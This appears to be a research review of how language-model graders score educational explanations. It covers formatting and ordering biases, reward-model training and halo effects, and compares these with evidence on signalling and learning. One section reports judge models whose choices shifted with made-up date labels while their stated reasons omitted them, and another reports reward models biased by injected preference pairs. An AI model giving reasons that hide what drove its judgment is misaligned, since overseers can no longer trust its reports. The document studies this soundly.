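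| Fault | Gemini's wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 1.2% |
| Unsuitable for the student's level | 5.4% |
| Irrelevant material | 21.6% |
| Too little depth or detail | 32.0% |

Each of these faults was present in 139 of the 715 explanations, so a grader that never reported a fault would have been wrong 19.4% of the time. Gemini was wrong more often than that on irrelevant material and on depth. It made about 229 errors on depth, but only 139 explanations were shallow, so at least 90 or so of those errors must have been false alarms.

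Some of those false alarms from Gemini may have been justified. The explanations were all shorter than 400 characters, so even the exemplary ones may have left something out. The official verdicts mostly followed from the type of teacher GPT-5 was imitating, and two expert teachers checked about 30% of them. A small Llama model's errors on depth fell from 28.8% to 4.8% after training on the dataset's verdicts, which suggests that the verdicts follow conventions a grader can't easily guess from the rubric.

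The results only partly support the idea that models judge surface features best. Gemini did better on advanced vocabulary, which is visible on the page, than on missing reasons, which are not. But it did better still on factual errors, which a grader can't find by looking at form. None of the planted faults involved the order of ideas, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini would have noticed a rule that came before its reason.

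### Shuffling the ideas

No paper posted since mid-2024 seems to have tested how a model grader scores an explanation after its ideas are reordered. The closest work concerns how well models can use text that is out of order.

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a question. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of these chains and tested whether models could still get the answer from them. On a set of difficult science questions, shuffling did not change the accuracy of two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Even with all the words in a chain scrambled, DeepSeek's accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition was 89.67%.

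A child reading Version A meets the rule before the reason, but a model can process the whole text and connect the ideas in any order. It might rate a badly ordered explanation as clear even though a learner would struggle with it. It might also detect the broken order and lower the score, even if it can still process the explanation. If a shuffled chain states its answer somewhere, a model may be able to extract that answer without following the argument.

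*The Order Effect* (2025) suggests the opposite. Shuffling the input for a range of tasks almost always lowered accuracy, and models were more vulnerable to shuffling when inputs were longer. Even changing the order of the choices in a multiple-choice question could lower accuracy. Order can therefore affect how well a model performs, but neither paper tests whether a model judges order the way a teacher would.

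### The two-by-two test

The full test of the claims about form and order needs four versions of each explanation. For the fraction example, they are:

| | Sound order | Broken order |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbered** | Steps that start from how many halves fit in 3 | Version A |
| **Plain** | Version B | A paragraph that starts from the rule |

The four versions should contain the same ideas and be about the same length. To break the order, the researchers would have to reword sentences as well as move them, so that every version still reads smoothly. For example, Version B's last sentence begins "Turning 1/2 upside down gives 2/1, which is 2, so people call this rule", and "this rule" would make no sense at the start. A judge might penalize that confusing wording instead of the order of ideas. The researchers would also have to tell the judges who the reader is, because whether an order is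 sound depends on the reader.

Each teacher should see only one version of a given explanation, because a teacher who saw all four would probably guess the purpose of the test. The experiment would also need many topics. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 400 teacher ratings would be enough to estimate the effect of form or order to within about 0.3 points. Forty teachers could provide these by rating ten explanations each, but the researchers would need more if ratings from the same teacher, or for the same topic, tended to be similar.

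Suppose the experiment produced these average ratings out of 10, which are invented.

| Version | Teachers | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered, sound order | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Plain, sound order | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Numbered, broken order | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Plain, broken order | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The form effect is the average score for the two numbered versions minus the average for the two plain ones. For teachers, that is 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5. The order effect is the average for the two sound versions minus the average for the two broken ones. For teachers, that is 7.75 − 4.75 = 3.0.

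| | Teachers | Model grader | Model minus teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form effect | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Order effect | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

These results would support both claims. The model adds three times as many points for numbering as the teachers do, but only a third as many for a sound order. The model's scores are also higher on average (7.25 compared with the teachers' 6.25), but adding a point to every score leaves these differences unchanged.

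A narrow range of scores is harder to account for. If a grader agreed with the teachers about everything but spread its scores only a third as widely, its order effect would also be 1.0. Its form effect would be only 0.17, so it would still weight order six times as heavily as form, as the teachers do. The model in the table gives form more weight than order. Researchers should therefore compare the ratio of the two effects as well as their sizes.

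Comparing Versions A and B directly avoids the problem of scale. The teachers rate B 2.5 points higher, while the model rates A 0.5 points higher, and stretching or shrinking the scores wouldn't reverse either ranking. But this comparison can't separate the effect of form from the effect of order.

Teachers could also differ widely from one another, which the averages would not show. If their order effects ranged from 0.5 to 5, a model with an effect of 1.0 would fall within that range, and a school that replaced the model with a randomly chosen teacher might see little change.

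Finally, numbering might matter mainly when the order is bad. Another grader might give both sound versions an 8, but give the broken version a 6 in plain prose and a 7.5 with numbered steps. Its average form effect would be only 0.75 points, but numbering would reduce the penalty for a broken order from 2 points to 0.5. This grader would treat well-ordered explanations fairly with or without numbers, and would be most likely to misjudge explanations like Version A.

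## Why might a language model reward visible structure?

In the editing experiments, some model graders switched to a worse answer when it had better formatting. This could have several causes, and more than one may apply. The cause matters because a badly worded rubric is easier to fix than a preference the model learned in training.

### The rubric may ask for it

A grader that rewards numbered steps may simply be following instructions. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had another model score single replies on four criteria. One criterion, clarity, is defined in the prompt as how easy a reply is to follow "based on structure alone", and is scored from 0 to 5. The judge must count the sentences and look for numbered steps, transitions and headings. A one-sentence reply can score at most 1,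 a longer reply without explicit structure can score at most 2 or 3, and only a reply with clear, explicit organization can score 4 or 5.

In one of the paper's examples, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. Hazra and colleagues say a good tutor would have the student substitute 2 and check, while a harmful one would give the answer, 5, with the full derivation. Suppose one tutor replies, "What does the left-hand side come to if you put 2 in place of x?", and another sets out the derivation in three numbered steps. The two replies would probably score as follows.

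| Criterion | Short hint | Numbered solution |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (0 to 5) | 1 at most | 4 or 5 |
| Challenges the learner (0 to 5) | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| Gives away the answer | No | Yes |
| Keeps on topic | Yes | Yes |

The hint scores higher on the two criteria closest to scaffolding but lower on clarity because it is one sentence long. The lower clarity score does little harm if readers look at the four scores separately, as Hazra and colleagues do. But a developer who chose a tutor by its clarity score would choose the one that does the student's work. The published scores differ widely between criteria. The tutors scored between 3.3 and 4.7 on clarity, but never above 0.21 on challenging the learner.

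The judge scores clarity without seeing the student's question, only the tutor's reply, so it has little basis for deciding whether the ideas come in an order that suits this student. Of the two fraction explanations, Version A could earn a 5 for its numbered steps and signposts. Version B, which is five sentences of plain prose, could earn at most a 3 unless the judge counted words like "so" as transitions.

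The benchmark's list of harms conflicts with this criterion. One harm is "fluency illusion", in which a clear, polished reply makes students feel they have mastered something without any check that they have. Another is "shallow procedural learning", or following steps without understanding why they work. In one test question, a student asks for the steps to make the plastic PVC, without much explanation. A bare numbered list would count as harmful but could still score well for clarity. Two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled a sample of replies to check the automated harm scores, but they didn't check the clarity scores.

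Rubric wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because formatting also misled the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, who were choosing the better of two general answers. If a grader still rewarded numbered steps under a rubric that told it to ignore form, something other than the rubric's wording would have to be the cause.

### Models may learn it from people's choices

The standard method for training reward models, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score, r, and uses the difference between two scores to predict which answer people will choose:

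probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices. If two answers differ only in that the chosen one has bold type, the model can fit that choice only by giving extra points for bold type. With a bonus of 2 points, the model would predict that the bold version wins 88% of the time.

A small number of such pairs may be enough to make a reward model prefer formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) started with 71,600 ordinary pairs and added artificial ones that marked the formatted answer as better. Roughly 500 of these favored bold type (0.7% of the training data) and roughly 1,000 favored lists (1.4%). The resulting reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The ordinary pairs may already have favored formatting,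 so the added pairs might not account for all of this preference. Filtering out biased examples only partly reduced the preference and made the reward model substantially worse on a general test.

People sometimes prefer a shorter answer with no more formatting than the alternative. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set built from votes like this, in which the rejected chatbot answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favored longer, more heavily formatted answers would get every pair wrong. The researchers selected these votes deliberately, so the test set doesn't show how often people choose this way. Reward models also don't simply copy people's preferences. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues altered, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

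This explanation fits reward models better than the prompted graders that schools are likely to use. A prompted grader is usually a chatbot whose training encouraged it to write answers that people like. It may have learned to write numbered lists without learning to favor them in other people's work. Researchers could check this by having the same model judge numbered and plain explanations before and after preference training. If it favored numbered steps just as strongly before the training, people's choices in that training couldn't be the source of the preference.

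### Graders may share shortcuts

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that much of the agreement between model graders is an "Evaluation Illusion", in which the judges write sophisticated criticism but base their scores on formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In the study, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored what 32 language models had written for 100 tasks. Each judge scored every piece at 11 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

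The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces of writing correlated at only 0.72. A stricter measure of agreement, which also drops when one judge consistently gives higher scores, was 0.67.

Averaging alone could produce this gap, so it isn't evidence of a shortcut. Suppose two judges score only substance, and each makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points on a single piece. When a model's scores are averaged over 100 pieces, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.2 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the two judges' averages will correlate at 1.5² / (1.5² + 0.2²), or 0.98.

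A second scoring method gives better evidence. Before seeing the writing, each judge set out what an expert would know about the task and which biases might affect its own scores, then wrote its own rubric. One task was a pitch to investors for an education company in China, which promised rapid growth in after-school tutoring although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. With an ordinary rubric, Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. With the second method, Gemini still gave it 9.9, but Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, partly because of the ban and partly because the pitch's figures didn't add up.

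The new method also reduced the correlation between judges, averaged over temperatures, from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's writing and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement was largely about surface features. But judges who write their own rubrics are no longer measuring the same thing, so they would probably agree less even if their first scores had been about substance. A follow-up test supports this explanation, since agreement more than doubled when the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria.

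The new method raised agreement by 0.22 for educational writing. Song and colleagues suggest that shared professional standards gave the judges something definite to agree on. If a fall in agreement indicates an illusion, this result is evidence against an illusion in education. The results by subject are also hard to reconcile with the large overall fall in agreement. Agreement rose by 0.27 for academic writing and fell by only 0.06 for literature, and Song and colleagues place finance and politics between the two.

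They also found that the judges tended to agree less about the better models' writing, and suggest surface features are enough to identify bad writing but not to rank good writing. But stronger models' writing may also vary less in quality, which would lower the correlation whatever the judges looked at. The pattern also has an exception, since the model with the worst writing was among those the judges agreed about least.

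The study didn't include human scores or vary the formatting while keeping the content the same. It is therefore a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof of quality, but only weak evidence that formatting caused the agreement. A more direct test would be to remove the formatting and have the judges score everything again. If they agreed as much as before, formatting couldn't be the main reason they agreed.

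### One strength may raise every score

Raters show a halo effect when a general impression, or one obvious strength, influences their scores for separate qualities. A lesson's tidy layout might then raise its scores for accuracy and sequence. Language models have an additional source of this effect, because a model that writes several scores in one response bases each later score partly on the earlier ones.

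Halo is hard to measure because people who write well in one respect often write well in others. To account for this, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, first predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion. Suppose the prediction is 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, a difference of 40 points each. If unexpectedly high scores for grammar often come with unexpectedly high scores for argument, the judge probably isn't scoring the two separately. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between these differences.

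Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on five criteria, with an average halo of 0.26. Trained human raters had scored two sets of American essays, with a halo close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the models seemed at least as prone to it as people. Sunkavalli then had the models score the same American essays on the same traits, and calculated the halo for models and people together.

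| American essays | Models: median and range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result. No model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters, and most showed less than either. Sunkavalli still considers the question open because the human raters' figures were so much higher in the second calculation than in the first. Halo is a plausible reason why a model might reward structure on unrelated criteria, but there is no good evidence yet that teachers do this any less. Halo could also explain why the people in Kewenig and colleagues' study favored the briefs with more headings most strongly when rating feasibility.

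Part of the models' halo seems to come from writing all the scores at once. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score each criterion in a separate request, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

These correlations don't show which quality influences the others, since they would look the same if a strong argument made the layout seem better. To test whether layout influences the other scores, a researcher could add headings to an essay and see whether its accuracy score changes. If only the organization score rose, a halo effect couldn't be spreading the benefit of visible structure to other scores.

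### A bad order may cost the model nothing

A grader could also prefer Version A because it failed to detect the problem with the order, even if the numbering had no effect. The grader may miss the problem because, unlike the child, it can already divide fractions.

The closest evidence is the shuffling experiment in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, in which models had to answer immediately from reasoning they had written themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after shuffling.

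| Task | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 78.0 → 78.0 | 91.3 → 90.9 | 88.7 → 89.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 58.1 → 55.6 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 78.8 → 78.8 |
| Programming | 55.9 → 46.3 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

The paper's headline loss of less than half a percentage point holds for mathematics but not for programming, where the models lost between 2.5 and 9.6 points.

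Models can tolerate shuffling partly because the reasoning usually states the answer. When the researchers blanked out the correct answer wherever it appeared in the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%, so the model could often work out the answer from the other numbers in any order. The model seems to have relied on order mainly when it had little other information. When the researchers blanked out all the letters as well as the answer, accuracy was 68.1% with the lines in order and 51.8% with them shuffled.

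This tolerance of shuffled mathematics probably doesn't come from learning what people like, because a version of OLMo that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions handled it just as well as the finished model.

The idea that any of this affects grading is only a conjecture. Finding an answer in your own notes is a different task from judging whether a nine-year-old could follow a page, and a reader who can cope with a bad order can still notice it. If the conjecture is right, moving the rule ahead of the reason should barely change a model grader's score. If the score fell as much as teachers' scores did, the conjecture would be wrong. Even if it is right, it explains only why a model might overlook a bad order, not why the model would give extra marks for lists.

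### Can we trust a grader's stated reasons?

Asking a grader why it gave a score may not settle which of these explanations is right, because the reasons models give are often incomplete. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. Half the pairs were answers from a forum for simple explanations, and half were creative writing. The researchers attached made-up labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 to one and 2025 to the other, then swapped the labels and asked again.

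| Judge, on the simple explanations | How much more often it chose the first answer when labelled 2025 instead of 1950 | Reasons that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% |

On creative writing, Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen mentioned it only 5% of the time, but the labels still shifted their choices by about 30 points. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date either, and its choices shifted by 71 points.

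Headings could influence a grader in the same way, and it could still attribute its score entirely to clear reasoning. But Marioriyad and colleagues tested labels, not formatting, and all six judges are now old. They also asked the judges for concise reasons, which leave out many things that influenced a decision.

Another approach is to ask a model which sentences most influenced its score, delete them, and see whether the score changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,230 transcripts of 15-minute segments from elementary mathematics lessons. Nine language models scored the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7, including how well it scaffolded students' thinking, and each listed the ten sentences that had most influenced its score. Deleting all ten lowered the most sensitive model's score by an average of about 0.39 points and changed the least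 sensitive model's score by 0.03.

In the three models that Bueno and colleagues checked, deleting random sentences of similar length had even less effect, so the models' lists weren't arbitrary. The small averages may also hide larger changes, because deleting an example of poor feedback can raise a score and offset a fall elsewhere. Ten sentences are only a small part of most transcripts.

Bueno and colleagues compared the language models' lists with those from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a prediction. On average, only one or two of the ten sentences matched. But the SHAP lists came from different, smaller models trained on scored transcripts, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the language models' lists were wrong about what influenced their scores. The scores were also poor. The best language model missed the expert's score by an average of 1.02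 points, whereas always guessing the same middling score would have missed by 0.96.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on the reasons it states. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They took good answers from a Taiwanese English test and had another model spoil each on one criterion. A version with bad grammar, for example, began "Three tour will be give". They compared a scoring model's internal activity on the good and spoiled versions and found a pattern associated with each criterion. They then added these patterns to the model's activity while it scored the spoiled answers.

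Huang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference which pattern they restored. A pattern that matched the problem raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the matching pattern's total effect. If the model kept the criteria apart, restoring the grammar pattern should have helped most when grammar was the problem. The pattern for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, while the one for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. Huang and colleagues say this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models' scores depend more on surface features of the language than on deeper quality.

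We might also expect this result from a model that judged each criterion separately and then added up the marks. Huang and colleagues measured one overall score, and in a simple sum, better vocabulary can make up for bad grammar. The models were much smaller than those people usually use as graders, and their scores agreed only modestly with human raters' scores. None of the criteria concerned headings or numbered steps, so we can't tell from the experiment how much weight a model gives to visible structure.

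## What helps students learn, and which ratings track it?

Rewarding headings and numbered steps is a mistake only if they don't help the reader learn. To test whether such features help, researchers have given some learners a plain version of a lesson and others the same lesson with cues that show what matters and how the lesson is organized.

### Headings, arrows and colors

Education researchers call these cues signals. Headings, bold type, arrows and a speaker's emphasis all count, so signalling covers much more than signposting phrases. A signal is supposed to direct attention without adding content.

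Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), written for teachers by a group at the Technical University of Munich, reviews a meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey that combines the results of 103 studies of signalling, with 12,201 participants. The table compares learners with and without signals, giving effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d. Recall means remembering the material, and transfer means applying it to new problems.

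| Learners or material | Effect of signals on recall | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Text with headings, bold type or similar aids | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| University students | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Secondary school students | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Elementary school students | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

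If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means that the average learner with signals remembered more than about 70% of learners without them did. For transfer, the figure is about 63%.

The second row is the closest to visible structure in a written explanation. Its result for recall comes from 57 comparisons, but its result for transfer comes from only nine. The last two rows are the most relevant to a child reading about fractions. Neither shows a clear benefit, but both are based on so few comparisons (seven for elementary school students and nine for mathematics) that a modest benefit is still possible. The meta-analysis attributes the mathematics result to the subject's abstract content and how little text its materials contain. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, and most of the comparisons involved university students.

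In one study, students aged 14 and 15 learned about electrical circuits from a computer program. For half of them, everything to do with voltage was blue, current was red and resistance was black. The other half saw the same material in black and white. The students who had seen the colors did better on a later paper test, which was in black and white for everyone. The color signals showed them which words and symbols belonged to the same quantity, which a beginner might not have known.

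*Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning* (Richter, Scheiter and Eitel, 2016) covers only signals that connect text with pictures. Across 2,464 participants, the correlation between the presence of signals and performance on comprehension and transfer was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.22). That converts to an effect size of about 0.35, close to the larger meta-analysis's figure for transfer. The two reviews probably share some studies, so this one isn't fully independent confirmation.

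Signals may work by saving mental effort. A reader can hold only a few things in mind at once, and searching a page for the important part uses some of that capacity. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention*, combined studies that asked learners how much effort the material took. Learning improved more in studies where signals reduced the reported effort more. Those studies could have differed in other ways, but the result fits this explanation.

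### Labels that explain a step

A worked example is a problem with its solution written out. Novices often remember the details of the example, such as its numbers, and miss the general procedure. In the 1990s, the psychologist Richard Catrambone tried adding subgoal labels, short headings that describe the purpose of each group of steps.

Margulieux, Morrison and Decker (2020), in *Reducing withdrawal and failure rates in introductory programming*, wrote labels for a university Java programming course. An experienced teacher solved problems while an analyst asked the reason for each step. Experts carry out many steps automatically and may reply only "that's how it's done", so the analyst keeps asking until the list of steps is enough to solve any new problem of the same kind. For an "if" statement, which runs code only when a condition holds, they identified three steps: diagram which lines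 go together, decide whether the condition is true, and follow the correct branch.

Two sections of the course used labelled examples and three used ordinary ones, with 265 students in total. The labelled examples took up five of the semester's fifteen weeks.

| Result | With labels | Without labels | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 48% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Average exam score | 75% | 72% | 0.20 (not significant) |
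| Exams taken, out of four | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.22 |

The quizzes came within a week of each new topic, so the labels may have helped most while a procedure was unfamiliar. Fewer students given labels failed or dropped the course.

The students also had to explain in plain English how they would solve a problem, and the researchers scored these answers without knowing who had used labels. On the first quiz, 68% of the students with labels gave an explanation that connected the relevant ideas, compared with 37% of the others. The students with labels had a similar advantage on two later quizzes. They did slightly worse on the question about loops inside other loops (12% compared with 19%), but this was the question on which the scorers couldn't agree reliably.

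Margulieux and colleagues didn't assign students to sections at random. With only five sections, a better teacher or a more motivated class could explain some of the difference.

Subgoal labels are visible structure, but writing good ones requires understanding the procedure. In Version A of the fraction explanation, the heading "Step 2" gives only the step's place in the sequence, whereas a heading such as "Find how many halves fit in one whole" would describe its purpose. A grader that only checked for labelled steps would treat the two headings alike.

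The wording of a label matters more to some learners than to others. In an early experiment, learners with a strong mathematics background solved new problems equally well whether the labels in their examples were meaningful or not, and did better than learners who had no labels. Learners with a weaker background succeeded only when the labels were meaningful. Having any label seems to have been enough to make the stronger learners work out what the steps had in common. Labels without meaning can therefore help some students, but they may not help those who most need an explanation.

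### When support gets in the way

Support that helps beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that people who already know a procedure still have to read the guidance and match it with what they know, which takes attention away from the problem. A child who can already divide by fractions might find it harder to follow Version A's four steps than to do the calculation.

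An average can hide this effect. If headings raised beginners' scores by 0.4 standard deviations and lowered advanced students' scores by 0.2, a study with equal numbers of each would report a benefit of 0.1, which is not close to the effect on either group.

The evidence for this effect of visible structure is mixed. Richter and colleagues found that signals helped mainly learners with little prior knowledge, and *Is it not too redundant?*, a study of software tutorials, describes the signalling meta-analyses as consistent with expertise reversal. The meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues suggests the opposite.

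| Prior knowledge | Effect of signals on recall | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| High | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The differences between the two rows weren't statistically significant, and they don't support the idea that experts gain less. The meta-analysis counted learners as having high prior knowledge if they scored above 50% on a pretest. A beginner could score that high on an easy test, which might explain part of the conflict.

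In *A meta-analysis of the segmenting effect*, Rey, Beege and colleagues examined a different kind of structure, in which designers split a continuous presentation into short parts. This helped people learn, and recall improved more for those with high prior knowledge than for those with little or none. A complete reversal would require structure to harm advanced learners. None of these averages shows that, so it would be premature to tell a grader that headings are only for beginners.

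### Changing the order

The evidence about order is much thinner. In *Interaction of instructional material order and subgoal labels on learning in programming* (Schaeffer, 2015), 138 undergraduates watched two videos about building a phone app, one giving general instructions and the other showing a worked example. Some students saw the instructions first and others the example first, with or without subgoal labels.

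Students who saw the example before the labeled instructions were better at outlining the procedure, but neither order nor labels affected how well students solved new problems or explained solutions. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If half the students saw each order, it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, the average effect of signals on transfer.

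Schaeffer also changed the order of two whole videos, a worked example and general instructions, and students can follow either without the other. But in the prerequisite graph for the fraction explanation, the rule depends on the ideas before it. Schaeffer's result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a reader meets a rule before its reason.

Some older experiments came closer to breaking dependencies of this kind. In the 1960s, many students used programmed textbooks, which divided a subject into short numbered frames with a question in each. Several researchers shuffled the frames, and students who read them out of order often did about as well on the final test as those who read them in order. Perhaps the students already knew some of the material, or pieced the ideas together once they had seen every frame. The programs were also short, and a bad order might do more harm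 over a whole course.

If model graders do favor headings and teachers favor a sound order, these experiments currently support the models' preference more strongly, at least for older students reading text. Neither preference has much support for elementary mathematics. A teacher may still be right that Version B is the better explanation, but that judgment rests more on an analysis of the task than on evidence that children learn more from it.

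### The feeling of having learned

Students are often poor judges of how much they have learned, so asking them may not be a reliable way to find out which explanations work.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues taught Harvard physics students one topic through a polished lecture and another by having them work on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Students scored higher on a test after the group work class but felt that they had learned less from it. The researchers suggest that students took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning, while the smooth lecture made them overconfident.

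The two classes differed in what students did as well as in how polished the teaching was. Shana Carpenter and colleagues came closer to testing polish alone in *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013). They filmed the same short talk on genetics twice. In one video the speaker faced the camera and spoke fluently, and in the other she leaned over her notes and read haltingly. People who watched the fluent version expected to remember more, but they didn't remember significantly more.

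Small obstacles in a text may not matter much either. In *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) combined the later research and found that making text harder to read had no overall effect on learning. Some early studies had suggested that people recall more from such text, perhaps because of the extra effort. A text's appearance can therefore change how easy it feels to read without changing what the reader learns.

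Polish sways students too, but these experiments don't show that teachers make the same mistake when they judge someone else's explanation. Teachers may be more skeptical because they have seen students fail after lessons that seemed clear. But they already know the material an explanation covers, so they can miss gaps in it.

Ratings of an AI tutor can also favour corrections over hints. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) analyses students' ratings of how helpful a tutor's feedback was after they had submitted work that failed. The top rating meant that the feedback was helpful and all the problems were fixed, and the next meant that it was helpful but some problems remained. A tutor that gave a good hint but left the student with more to do could therefore be rated lower than one that simply supplied the correction. Students rated the feedback for only about 38% of the sampled submissions,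 and those who did may not have been typical. The researchers don't treat the ratings as a measure of learning.

### Do ratings of a lesson predict progress?

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared ratings of teaching with students' progress, using data on fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classes in four American school districts. Trained experts had watched videos of the lessons and rated them on established rubrics. The data also included an estimate of each teacher's "value added", meaning how much their students gained in a year compared with what the students' earlier results and circumstances would predict.

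Sixteen language models then rated transcripts of the same lessons, using three kinds of prompt. One item was how well the teacher dealt with students' errors. Under the prompt, a high score required addressing the root of a misunderstanding "rather than repairing just the procedure or fact", so this item was close to what teachers mean by scaffolding.

Hardy and Kim compared two sets of ratings by checking, for every pair of lessons, whether both sets rated the same lesson higher. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs on which the two sets agree minus the share on which they disagree. Without ties, a tau of 0.12 means agreement on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts' ratings did only slightly better than guessing.

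| What the experts rated | Kendall's tau with students' gains | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 | 56% |
| Managing behavior | 0.07 | 54% |
| Dialogue about the content | 0.02 | 51% |
| Dealing with students' errors | 0.02 | 51% |

These figures come from a preliminary check; in the main comparison, the experts' figures ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. Even a perfect rating of one lesson would be a poor guide to a whole year, because teachers have good and bad days and test scores depend on much besides teaching. Earlier research that averaged several experts' ratings also found weak relationships, with ordinary correlations of 0.09 for a mathematics rubric and 0.18 for a general one.

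The models did worse. Models that agreed more with the experts didn't track students' gains any better, and many gave higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students had gained less. Prompting the models to reason first made no measurable difference. Combining models often made the results worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only the lessons on which three models agreed, so agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

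Noise alone would tend to push the relationship between the ratings and gains towards zero, so a run of negative results is worrying. But the 16 models rated the same lessons, and their ratings were more like each other's than like the experts', so the results are weaker evidence than 16 independent negative results would be.

Hardy and Kim suggest that training on much the same text explains a large part of the problem. They estimate that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the models' errors. However, the variation shared by every model and prompt was also only about 14%. Most of the rest came from models and prompts responding differently to particular lessons, or couldn't be separated from random error. The results offer only limited support for a single bias that all the models learned in training.

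The study doesn't test visible structure either, because classroom speech has no headings. Hardy and Kim think the models may have relied on fluency, warmth and student participation, but they didn't vary any of these. In addition, the experts had seen the lessons, while the models had only transcripts.

### Ratings of tutors

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on AI tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that many studies rate how well a tutor teaches, but far fewer measure what people learn from it. Evidence about transfer and retention is especially scarce. The studies that do measure learning show that these tutors can help, but the results depend on how the tutors structure the teaching, whether students engage, and how researchers test learning.

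Lee and colleagues used a classifier to rate how much help a chatbot gave students in a university course on AI, then compared those ratings with the students' scores on exams taken without the chatbot. The students' earlier results and the kinds of messages they sent explained between 12% and 30% of the variation in exam scores. Adding the average amount of help they had received raised this by only one or two percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

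The amount of help may still matter. More than 95% of the chatbot's replies were explanations or complete solutions, so hardly any students received mostly hints. The ratings did predict what students wrote next. After an explanation, 40.5% of students' next messages were questions about concepts, compared with 26% after a complete solution. But the explanations may not have caused these questions, since students who want to understand a topic may ask for explanations in the first place.

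A rating can't predict learning well if the grader misreads what the tutor did. In a chemistry conversation reported in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), the tutor asked a question beginning "Can you recall" and then answered it. Under an explicit rule in the rubric, tutors who answer their own question get no credit for scaffolding. A human rater followed this rule, but the model grader gave the tutor credit for scaffolding and for leaving the student something to do.

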